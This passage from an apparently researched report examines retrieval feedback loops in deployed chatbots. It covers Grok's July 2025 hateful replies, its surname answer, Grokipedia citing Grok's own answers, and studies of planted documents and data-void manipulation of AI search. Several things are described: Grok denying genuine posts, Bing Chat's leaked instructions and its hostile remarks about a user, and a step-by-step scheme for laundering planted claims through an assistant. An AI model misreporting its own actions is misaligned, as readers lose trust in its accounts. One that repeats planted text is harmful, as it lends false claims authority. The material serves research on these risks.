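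Grok may also be drawing effort away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. The numbers of contributors, note requests, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection in the three months after the launch. Three months is a short baseline, and the earlier period included a presidential inauguration, so part of the shortfall may have other causes. Bobek and colleagues found no sign of the effect on individual posts, where the number of Grok requests didn't predict whether anyone would request a note.

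If the decline is real, it would weaken one of the few signals on X that don't depend on Grok. X has also let AI contributors write notes since September 2025, and according to Indicator, their share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January.

### Moltbook, where agents read agents

Grok's threads on X still contain people's posts, but almost all the text on Moltbook is machine-written. Moltbook is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. Its users are AI agents, language models that post and comment through software their owners set up. If reading machine-written text were enough to make a model's output converge, the effect should be easy to see there.

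Early studies found a lot of repetition. According to *Agents in the Wild* (2026), 51.2% of comments were exact duplicates of templates, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Posts were more varied, with 79.4% containing original content. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports that the repeated texts were word-for-word copies and that paraphrases were rare. A language model that picked up an idea from other posts would normally reword it, so the exact copies suggest that scripts produced the repeated texts.

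Other findings also point to scripts. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced 32% of all comments in the first two weeks to four accounts that coordinated their posts to within a second. Their share of activity fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes. Because scripts can also produce repetition, the amount of repetition alone is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

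Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, because they followed the same agents over time. They selected 30,076 agents that posted regularly from a dataset of 13.5 million posts and comments up to mid-June. They converted each text into a list of numbers and measured the distance between texts, which is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated Reddit posts.

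Texts that one agent wrote in the same week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for a Reddit user's texts. The distance between an agent's own texts shrank by about 0.013 a week over its first four weeks. Agents also moved closer to one another, but by only 0.0024 a week, and this trend became uncertain when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week. Neither distance shrank among Reddit users.

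At 0.013 a week, an agent loses only about 0.04 between its first week and its fourth, while the gap between agents and Reddit users is 0.3. Most of the sameness was therefore present from the start and must come from the models or from their owners' instructions. The later narrowing was also mainly within each agent, which can happen without any influence from other agents' posts. Moltbook agents can keep a memory, so an agent may be rereading its own notes. A narrow task can have the same effect, and one owner told the researchers that an agent with a task eventually loses interest in everything else.

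Other studies disagree about whether the platform as a whole converged. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that average content soon stabilized while individual posts remained diverse, and that agents hardly adapted to those they interacted with. That paper dates from February, though, and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) points out that most early analyses used only the platform's first days.

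*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares six months of Moltbook, with 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments, to Reddit in 2008, when Reddit first let users create communities. Moltbook's communities resembled one another more than Reddit's did, with an average distance of 0.615 compared with 0.662, and the gap widened over time. The researchers compared only post titles, and the two sets of posts are 18 years apart, so part of the difference may come from what people and agents chose to discuss.

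### How much of Moltbook people steered

It is also unclear how far Moltbook's agents acted on their own. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled its claimed 1.5 million agents, and reporters found a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from activity prompted by people. Agents normally wake on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% posted irregularly enough to suggest a person's involvement, and the rest were in between.

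Li used a shutdown of about 44 hours as a partial test. Owners had to log their agents back in by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That fits the theory, but timing is an imperfect sign of autonomy. It was unrelated to whether an account's posts looked promotional or like set tasks, and an owner can put scripted posts on a regular schedule. Li also examined six viral phenomena, including the agents' invented religion and their claims to be conscious, and could trace none of them to a clearly autonomous agent.

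Owners' involvement may have kept some agents' output varied. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners and asked those who had changed their agent's set-up what they had last changed. Among owners of agents with more varied output, 39.4% named the model's settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 5.9% of the others. How often owners intervened made no clear difference. The survey is small and can't establish cause, but it fits the idea that new material from outside, which would be a stable signal in Hardt's terms, slows the narrowing.

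### What the records leave out

None of these datasets identifies a retrieval loop directly, because they record what Grok posted but not what it had read. Some replies hint at its sources. In a thread in *@GrokSet* about a shooting in Toronto, a user asked about illegal guns, and part of Grok's answer began "Data from X shows users discussing". The answer did not identify those users, so nobody can tell whether any of the posts behind it were Grok's own or repeated something Grok had said.

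In another thread, Grok told a user that a judge in Florida had refused to unseal certain court records but that the details varied by source. The user replied with the judge's name and the president who had appointed her. Grok thanked the user and repeated both facts as "confirmed from multiple sources". Readers of the thread can't tell whether Grok found the facts in a new search or took them from the user's post.

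Within threads, researchers can at least see when Grok could have read its own earlier posts. About half of the requests that Mei and colleagues collected came deep in a conversation, often after other exchanges with Grok. *@GrokSet* preserves the order of posts, so a researcher could count the threads in which Grok answered the same question twice and check how often the second answer repeated an error in the first, although agreement alone would not prove a feedback loop.

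Grok leaves about 38% of requests unanswered, so some threads contain a second request with no earlier Grok reply above it. Researchers could compare these with threads where Grok answered the first request. If its mistakes were more alike in the threads where it had answered, that would be evidence that it was drawing on its own reply. The two groups of threads would have to be otherwise similar, which is doubtful because X gave paying users higher limits in 2025 and Grok may skip some kinds of question more than others. Researchers would also need to collect new data starting from the requests, since *@GrokSet* starts from the replies.

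## Incident reports from deployed chatbots

When a chatbot fails badly enough in public, outsiders can learn some of what it had read, because users publish recordings of its searches and the company, which holds the full logs, comes under pressure to explain. In July 2025, xAI published two such explanations within four days, one about a wave of antisemitic replies and the other about the surname "Hitler".

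### The events of 8 July 2025

Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend, xAI changed Grok's published system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) adds that such claims had to be "well substantiated". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes an antisemitic reply by Grok from Sunday 6 July.

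xAI's own timeline starts a day later. The Dutch page *groks instructies* reproduces the company's full statement, according to which xAI updated a "code path upstream of the @grok bot" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. This was software separate from the language model, and the update added a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input. xAI's staff noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update.

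Grok's best-known replies concerned an X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg, which had posted gleefully about children who died in floods in Texas. Grok wrongly identified a woman in a video screenshot as the account's owner and made an antisemitic remark about the surname Steinberg. When users asked what the remark meant, Grok answered with stereotypes about Jews. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021 and no sign of a link between the woman and the account. CBS News reported that several users noticed Grok seemed to be taking its information from far-right troll accounts.

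The attention then led users to send Grok more prompts. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted approvingly about Grok's replies. Under his post, a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with the supposed problem, and Grok named Hitler. Elsewhere on X, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into worse replies. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*.

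In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers from both parties complained that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour. Grok averaged about 13,000 replies an hour in the autumn. If it replied at the same rate in July, the trope appeared in roughly 1% of its replies that hour. Most users who tagged Grok that day may have seen nothing unusual.

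### Competing explanations

xAI published its explanation late on Friday 11 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes. It blamed three of the added instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reader engaged. Together, xAI said, these lines made Grok "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings", including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

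xAI said it had found the three lines through "ablations", which means removing parts of the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. This is the right kind of test, and nobody else has reported one for this incident. But xAI didn't publish the results or the threads it used, so outsiders can't tell how much removing those lines reduced the behaviour.

*No Grok No*, a long commentary written on 9 July and posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally while the public one went wrong. This supports xAI's claim that the language model was not at fault. Either a fault in the public bot's instructions or the hostile threads that only the public bot was reading would explain the difference.

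The reply of 6 July is harder to reconcile with xAI's account, because Grok posted it before the update. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* also described a turn towards antisemitism "over the last couple days", which is longer than 16 hours. The faulty update can't have created this tendency, though it may have made it much worse.

Musk put more of the blame on users. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. PC Gamer reported that he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate it, which was closer to xAI's explanation. Some evidence supports the claim that users manipulated Grok. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot, and the "MechaHitler" reply seems to have answered a user who pressed it to choose between two offensive names. *No Grok No* also warns that messages to Grok can contain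 invisible instructions, so a screenshot of an apparently spontaneous remark may not show the text that prompted it.

*xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025) quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called Musk's claim that users had manipulated an overly compliant Grok "easily falsified". Johnston said that in one of the most widely shared examples, Grok started the antisemitism in a thread that had contained none, and several users pushed back without success. This counts against Musk's explanation because there was no bigoted user for Grok to comply with, and a bot that was merely too compliant should have given way to the users who objected.

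Johnston's example also shows that Grok could produce hateful replies even when the thread contained no hateful posts. Another added instruction, which told Grok that it "must mention" any news or backstory related to a post, may help explain such cases, although xAI did not include it among the three it blamed. Engadget reported that Grok brought up Cindy Steinberg unprompted in other posts. The instruction could have caused this if a search supplied her name, and by then the posts mentioning her would have included Grok's own replies and people's reactions to them. That would be a retrieval loop through platform search, but this is a guess because nobody has published the searches behind those replies.

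Many journalists and experts pointed to the published system prompt. NPR traced the behaviour to the line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on the Tuesday of the incident. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. This explanation fits the timing of the early reply better than xAI's does, since the line and the reply date from the same weekend.

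However, the line about political correctness can't be sufficient in every setting. Willison found it again in the prompt for the new model, Grok 4, on 11 July, and nobody reported a similar wave of replies from that product. But he was using the private chat, and the same words might do more harm in a bot that reads strangers' arguments. A user quoted in *No Grok No* pointed to a larger edit, made two days before the incident, that removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and web search results. If that edit mattered, it is more relevant to feedback than the line about political correctness, because it would have given every retrieved post more influence over the answer.

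*No Grok No* leaned towards a change in the model's training as the main cause, with the prompt edits contributing. In June, Musk had asked users for "divisive facts" on which to train Grok, and many of the replies were false. But this theory contradicts xAI's statement that the problem was independent of the language model. It also makes the private version's normal behaviour hard to explain, unless the two products ran on different models.

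These causes could have acted together. The weekend's prompt changes may have made Grok more likely to post bigoted claims and to trust what it found on X, and the 7 July update then added an instruction to match the tone of the thread it was in. xAI admitted that the posts Grok read strongly affected what it wrote. It is much less certain that Grok's own posts had this effect.

The best sign that Grok's own posts influenced it is in its conversations. CBS News reported that Grok admitted several times that it had misidentified the woman, but kept making antisemitic comments about the seemingly fictional Steinberg, sometimes later in the same conversation. Its earlier replies were part of those threads, so it may have been matching its own tone. But the faulty instructions were also still in place and could have produced each remark independently of the earlier ones. After the repair, xAI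 simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies. Running those threads under the old instructions, with and without Grok's own posts, would have separated the two causes.

Repetition alone doesn't show that a chatbot is in a feedback loop. In May 2025 Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. In a statement quoted by Gruber (2025), xAI attributed this to "an unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt. A single instruction included with every request was enough to put the same subject into unrelated threads, without any reply influencing another.

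### How the surname came back

The surname case is the clearest documented example of a complete retrieval loop. It began with the "MechaHitler" reply of 8 July, which Grok wrote while running on an older model, Grok 3. The reply was grotesque enough to become a meme, and people shared it in screenshots, jokes and news stories. xAI deleted some of Grok's posts but could not delete the retellings, which were on other accounts and websites.

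xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. On 13 July a user, Riley Goodside, asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to return its surname and no other text. It answered "Hitler". Goodside published a screen recording in which it gave the same answer in five separate chats, according to TechIssuesToday (2025). Two days later xAI explained what had happened in between. Grok has no surname, so it searched the internet, and the search picked up the meme. The model then turned a joke name from the previous week into an answer about itself.

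The loop seems to have repeated almost immediately. Goodside and others posted the answer on X, and their posts became search results too. TechIssuesToday describes a screenshot in which Grok's displayed reasoning refers to recent X posts showing Grok 4 Heavy replying "Hitler" when asked for its surname. The answer was easier to reach this time because the new posts answered the user's exact question. The first time, the model had to derive a surname from a meme about something else.

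Retrieval explains this better than training does. Grok 4 came out one day after the original reply, which left almost no time for the meme to enter its training data. xAI also dealt with the problem by changing the prompt, mainly by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

One model wrote the original text and its successor read it. Their shared name, Grok, connected them. The models in *RAG Collapse* may have favoured articles in their own style, but this case can be explained without such a preference. A search for facts about Grok finds what people have been posting about Grok, and that week much of it concerned the events of 8 July.

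The question also had no correct answer that people could post to counter the meme, because Grok has no surname. In Hardt's terms, there was no stable signal. If a user asks whether a bridge has collapsed, by contrast, people near the bridge can post what they see, and their reports don't depend on Grok. An assistant is probably most vulnerable to its own earlier output on questions about itself, so the surname case is a poor guide to how easily an assistant's false report about a bridge would feed back into its later answers.

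The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Many news outlets recorded the original reply, and Goodside's recording documents the answer. The only evidence for the search that connected them is xAI's statement. The company could check its logs, and the admission was embarrassing, but less damaging than saying that it had trained the model to give that answer. The evidence for the second turn is a user's screenshot.

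It is also unclear how often Grok gave this answer. TechIssuesToday found users who got "Smith", "4" or "none" instead, and others who got "Hitler" from the ordinary version of Grok 4. Goodside's five identical answers in a row would happen about one time in 20 even if the true rate were only 55%. The chats also weren't independent, because searches made close together would return many of the same posts.

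Grok 4 Heavy's design may have made its answers look better supported than they were. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, it runs several agents in parallel, and they compare findings before settling on an answer. This can catch a mistake that only one agent makes. But if all of them search for Grok's surname and find the same meme, their agreement is no more reliable than a single search.

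### Searching for an opinion

Shortly before the surname reports, users had found that Grok 4 also searched when they asked for its opinions. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict. It searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel".

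Nothing in the system prompt that Willison obtained told Grok to search for Musk's views. He suspected that Grok did so when a question called for an opinion because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The wording of the question mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of arguments on both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that Grok did not look to Musk when asked about the best type of mango.

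Grok reading Musk's posts isn't a retrieval loop, because Musk wrote them, not Grok. But Grok could also search for its own past statements. Willison describes a screenshot from another user who asked Grok the same question. Grok first searched X for posts from its own account containing the phrase "Israel Palestine". It found none, so it searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". After going through 40 web pages, it answered "Palestine".

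This is good evidence that Grok sometimes tried to base an answer on its own earlier statements, but weaker evidence that it succeeded, because the screenshot lists Al Jazeera, NPR and CNN among the sources without showing which articles Grok read. Some of these outlets had covered Grok's antisemitic posts that week, so the results could have included reports about Grok or only news about the conflict.

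The empty search of X is also surprising. Grok was posting around two million replies a week by the autumn, and more than a third of its conversations touched on politics. Even if it posted much less in July, it had probably written about Israel and Palestine many times. The exact phrase may have been too narrow, or the search tool may have left out Grok's own account. Leaving out the account would stop Grok from finding its posts directly on X, but not from finding the news stories and screenshots. One failed search can't distinguish between these explanations, but a user could have tested them by searching for a phrase Grok was known to have posted.

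xAI confirmed the general pattern on 15 July. Asked "What do you think?", it said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. Two days earlier, a developer's note in the system prompt had stated that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", The Decoder reports. xAI therefore seems to have regarded its new instructions as a stopgap for a habit that the model had acquired in training.

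### Tay and Bing Chat

Journalists often compared Grok with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew after 16 hours. Tay's replies drew on its conversations with users, who got it to post racist and antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft blamed the messages on an attack by trolls.

The documented influence on Tay's replies was other people's posts. Some users told it to repeat their words. Tay's offensive posts attracted more people who wanted to provoke it, as Grok's did nine years later, but there is no good evidence that Tay learned from its own posts. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that Tay and Grok both seemed to take in information in real time, which he considers riskier. Tay is a precedent for the part of the July 2025 incident in which hostile users steered Grok, but not for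 the surname case.

Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023 and connected to its search engine, came closer to a full loop. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got the chatbot to reveal its confidential instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked it what it thought of him, it searched the web, found out what he had done, and described him as a threat to its security. Within days, the chatbot's output had returned to it through a user's posts and the coverage of them.

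Bing Chat answered in private, so its answers could get back to it only if someone published them, and people mostly published the strange ones. The same was true in the surname case, where Grok 4 Heavy answered in private chats and users posted its answers on X.

In March 2023, Bing Chat repeated another chatbot's mistake, The Verge reported. Someone on the technology forum Hacker News had joked that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Bard repeated the joke to a user as fact. The user posted the answer on Twitter, a news site wrote about the post, and Bing Chat cited the article as evidence that Bard had been shut down. Bing Chat soon corrected the error.

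The error passed from one assistant to another, so this was not a feedback loop, but it still shows how a claim can look better supported at each step. Google's chatbot repeated an anonymous user's joke as a statement about itself, which then became a news story. Bing Chat read the story and treated the chatbot's answer as fact.

### Deleted posts and company statements

Much of what people know about the July incident comes from screenshots, because xAI deleted many of the posts. It missed some, at least at first, and a news report in the AI Incident Database quotes one reply that was still online at publication. Journalists could compare such posts with the screenshots, but for most of the deleted posts, the public cannot recover the full thread or any hidden text in the request.

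Asking Grok is not a reliable way to check what it has posted. On Sunday 6 July 2025, it answered a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The post went viral and disappeared almost a day later. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025) recounts that Grok then told several users the screenshots were fake. They were real, and the newsletter had a screen recording of the original post.

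Deletion may have contributed to these denials. Once the original was gone, a search of X could find only pictures of it and arguments about whether they were genuine. The denials were also public posts, so a later search might return several statements by @grok that the reply had never existed. In that case, removing a bad post would have made the denials self-reinforcing. This is only a possibility, because the report doesn't establish whether Grok searched before it answered, and a model that receives no record of its past posts could also make up a denial.

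Company statements are hard to verify. Only xAI can see the complete input behind each reply, and it has an interest in blaming old code rather than its model, its training data or its owner's wishes. Lawmakers wrote to xAI with questions about its training data and its testing before release, and gave it until 11 August to answer. They did not ask what Grok reads when it composes a reply, or whether that includes its own posts.

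The surname case is documented well enough to prove that a retrieval loop is possible in a working product. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how common such loops are, because they don't come from a random sample of posts. Grok had made about 15.5 million posts by early July 2025, according to Spitfire News, and journalists looked at the outrageous ones. If Grok misread a report about a bridge and repeated the wrong date for a week, the error would probably go unreported.

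Publicity also affects the loops it reports, since every article about Grok's surname gave later searches another page linking Grok with Hitler. Reported loops are therefore likely to be unusually strong, and those that attract little attention go uncounted, so adding up the incidents would not give even a rough estimate of the average loop gain.

### Grok's answers in Grokipedia

Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, provides better evidence than most of these incidents because its articles list their sources. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles, or 99.8%, within three days. They found 232 citations of posts by @grok, compared with none in the corresponding Wikipedia articles. Another 1,050 citations linked to Grok conversations that users had shared.

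A user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok wrote a long answer that mentioned the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal and ended by describing the material as "some solid, some speculative". The conversation became public through a link. Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt then mentioned the scandal's aftermath in its opening section and cited the conversation as its source.

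This route is short and open to anyone. Grok answered a user's slanted question, and the answer became a reference for an encyclopedia that Grok also writes. The claim about Verhofstadt may well be accurate, since the scandal was real. But the user's request for damaging information probably affected which facts the answer included, and readers of the article would not know about the request unless they opened the link. The warning that some of the material was speculative was also easy to lose when the encyclopedia cited the answer.

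Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". "Citogenesis" comes from an older joke in the web comic *xkcd*, in which someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and Wikipedia then cites the journalist. In auto-citogenesis, a language model can both add the unsourced claim and later repeat it without checking it.

The two kinds of citation total only about 1,280, or around one in 35,000 of all citations on Grokipedia, judging by other figures in the study. But citations can greatly understate influence. More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia, yet the whole site cited Wikipedia and its sister projects only 445 times. Grok's earlier answers could likewise have affected articles that don't cite them. Citations can also overstate influence, since a language model may attach a source to a sentence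 it would have written anyway.

Grokipedia later gained a second feedback route when Grok, which reviews proposed changes to the articles, also began to propose them. By December 2025 its suggestions outnumbered those from people, and they eventually made up more than three quarters of the total, according to an analysis reported by the Columbia Journalism Review. The model reads an article it wrote, suggests a revision and decides whether to accept it. People still send in corrections, which can add outside information, but Grok reviews those too.

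The legal publication Lawfare found that Grokipedia had effectively stopped updating in April 2026, as Masnick (2026) reported that August in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April*. Even a well-sourced sentence about SpaceX's stock market launch was still waiting for review. xAI resumed updates in September. Such a freeze keeps Grok's new mistakes out of the encyclopedia, but it also keeps out corrections, and other systems can go on reading the old articles.

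Other AI systems cite Grokipedia. In a test by The Guardian, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited it nine times in answer to more than a dozen questions, and Gizmodo got similar results. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* summarises a much larger test by the marketing software company Ahrefs. ChatGPT referred to Grokipedia in about 263,000 answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%, and to the English Wikipedia in 2.9 million answers, or 21%.

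Some questions carry more risk than the average. Chatbots seem to use Grokipedia mainly for obscure or very specific questions, on which there may be few other pages to contradict it. A mistake about a minor historical figure would then be more likely to reach the answer than a mistake about a famous one, and readers would be less likely to notice it.

When ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, Grok's text reaches another company's assistant, much as Bard's error reached Bing Chat. The loop would be complete only if the text came back to Grok. That could happen if people post ChatGPT's answers on X, or more directly if Grok searches Grokipedia. xAI's documentation includes an example that shows developers how to set up such a search. None of these reports traces a claim from one of Grok's replies on X through a Grokipedia article and into a later reply. A researcher could look for such a case by starting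 from the roughly 1,280 references to Grok's own words, asking Grok about the claims they support, and checking which sources it cites.

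## What studies of deliberate manipulation show

A user asked Grok for dirt on Guy Verhofstadt and got an answer that Grokipedia later cited. That user planted no text and may not have expected the citation. An organised group could also plant text for the assistant to read before it answers.

### How a group can exploit the loop

A group trying to manipulate an assistant would pick a question that few people have written about and publish text that answers it. Someone would then ask a public assistant the question, and if the assistant repeated the claim, the group would cite its answer as independent support. Suppose a few accounts report cracks in a footbridge that nobody else on X mentions. A reader asks Grok whether the bridge is safe, and Grok replies that several users have seen cracks. The accounts can share Grok's reply instead of their own posts, and later searches for the bridge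 can find the reply too.

The last step is valuable because it separates the claim from the people who made it up. Readers may question who wrote an anonymous post about cracks, but Grok has a familiar name and no obvious interest in the bridge. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that chatbots gave a Russian fake "the authority of an answer rather than a post", though she doesn't measure that authority. The survey experiment by Renault and colleagues offers some support, since the bots' fact checks changed people's beliefs, although supporters of the two parties weren't equally impressed by Grok's name.

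A published answer may also influence the assistant more than the posts it was based on. The models in *RAG Collapse* cited articles based on their own answers several times as often as other pages. If Grok has the same tendency, a manipulator could influence it more by getting a claim into one of its replies than by adding another post.

By posting persistently, the group could keep a claim in circulation that would otherwise disappear, even if the loop doesn't grow by itself. In an invented example with a loop gain of 0.6, a claim that starts with 100 copies dies out after about 250 copies in total. But if the group adds 100 posts every turn, the number of new copies per turn climbs towards 250 and stays there. When the group stops, the next three turns bring 150, 90 and 54 new copies.

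### Group size and rare signals

The effect of a group depends on how much other people have written about its subject as well as on how large it is. Moritz Hardt, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and two colleagues made this precise in 2023 in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, which analyses users who coordinate the data they supply to a model in training. Let α be the group's share of the training data. The group adds a signal to its data, such as an unusual phrase, along with the answer it wants the model to learn. Let ξ be the share of everyone else's data that contains the same signal. If the model always picks the most common answer in its data for a given input, it will give the group's answer in at least

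1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

of the cases where the signal appears, even if everyone else's data point to a different answer.

A group that supplies 0.1% of the data is therefore guaranteed success in 99% of cases if its signal occurs in one in 100,000 of the other examples. If the signal occurs in one in 1,000, the guarantee falls to 0.1%, because other people then supply about as many examples with that signal as the group does. So a small group can control what a model learns about something rare but have almost no effect on what it learns about something common.

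The formula is about training, but the same reasoning helps with retrieval, where what matters is the group's share of the texts that a search returns. Ten posts about cracks in the footbridge make up 83% of the matches if only two other posts mention the bridge, but 0.1% if 10,000 others do. Ranking can raise or lower that share, and an assistant that weighs its sources might reject a claim even if a large majority of the texts make it.

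*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies a scenario in which fans of a little-known artist agree to add one new song to playlists they already own and coordinate where in each list it goes. The researchers tested this on a recommendation model that a major streaming service had made public. The model takes an ordered playlist and suggests songs to follow.

With as few as 60 playlists, the song's share of recommendations could reach 25 times its share of the training data. The published abstract, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), instead reports that groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. The fans only had to assume that the model had learned the statistical patterns in the playlists, without knowing how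 it worked. Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, so listeners would have had little reason to notice the campaign.

Both figures are the upper end of the results. Even at 25 times its share of playlist entries, a song that makes up one in a million entries would get only 25 in a million recommendations. The study shows that coordination can make a small group much more influential than its size suggests. But it measured the visibility of songs, which can't be true or false, so it doesn't show that the same number of accounts could get an assistant to repeat a false claim.

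### Planted documents in retrieval systems

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an influential early experiment with planted documents, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each target question to a database of millions. The models then gave the answer the researchers had chosen about 90% of the time. Five texts are less than 0.0005% of such a database, but that share is a poor measure of their influence, because they can be all the model reads if the search software passes it only five passages.

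Results from 2026 depend much more on the model. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tested six language models against five methods of planting text, using two standard question collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, open-weight models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 often gave the planted answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini mostly declined to answer, and the older GPT-4o-mini fell in between. On MS MARCO, the researchers could trace an answer to a particular planted text less often.

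A model that declines to answer avoids repeating the falsehood, but it can still help a group that only wants to suppress the truth. If a bridge collapses and planted posts make Grok say it can't tell whether that happened, people near the bridge lose a useful warning. Success rates that count only repeated falsehoods don't capture this effect.

These tests used collections that the researchers controlled, but *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the live web. A data void is a subject on which searches find little or no reliable information. The team invented 56 harmless claims on such subjects, for example that small aircraft are always red, and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers.

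The planted page or its content appeared in 31% of the answers. The success rate varied widely with the site that hosted the page, as this table shows.

| Assistant | Established site | New site that the team submitted to Google | New site that the team left for search engines to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

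Getting into the search results was therefore the main obstacle. Writing the page in a style meant to appeal to AI search had no large effect. Claims attached to breaking news did best, with about 3.6 times the average odds of success after adjustment for other factors. Questions that presupposed a conspiracy did worst.

Asking sceptically did little to keep the planted material out of answers. It appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sceptical questions did lead to more warnings: among answers that used or cited the planted page, 41% of those to sceptical questions expressed some doubt about it, compared with 16% of those to neutral questions. When the team worked more of the page's own vocabulary into the neutral questions, the share of answers containing the planted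 material rose from 31% to 39%. This matters because people who have heard a rumour tend to ask about it in the rumour's words.

Guerra and colleagues counted an answer as a success for the attacker even if it included a warning or merely listed the planted page as a source. By a stricter count, the planted content appeared without a warning in 109 of the 504 answers, or 22%. The claims were also invented, so no real sources directly contradicted them. When the team tied one claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, only one answer in nine included it. But only one page supported each claim, and a campaign could use many pages that seem to confirm one another.

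The fall from 90% in 2024 to 31% doesn't show that assistants have become three times safer, because Zou and colleagues put their texts straight into the database, while Guerra and colleagues had to get theirs through a real search engine, and the two teams defined success differently. The comparison between models in *Needle-in-RAG* is better evidence of progress, because all six were given the same planted texts. Even so, a single page can still mislead chatbots. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published a hoax about hot-dog-eating journalists on his own little-visited website, and chatbots repeated it, as he described in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

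None of these experiments used posts on X or included Grok. Guerra and colleagues waited ten days for AI companies' crawlers to reach their pages on the established site and took their main measurements after 25 days. A post on X can become searchable within an hour, which would favour a manipulator during breaking news, when gaps in coverage may close within a day. But X's users can contradict a false post in the replies, which no reader could do on the planted pages.

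### The dispute over the Pravda network

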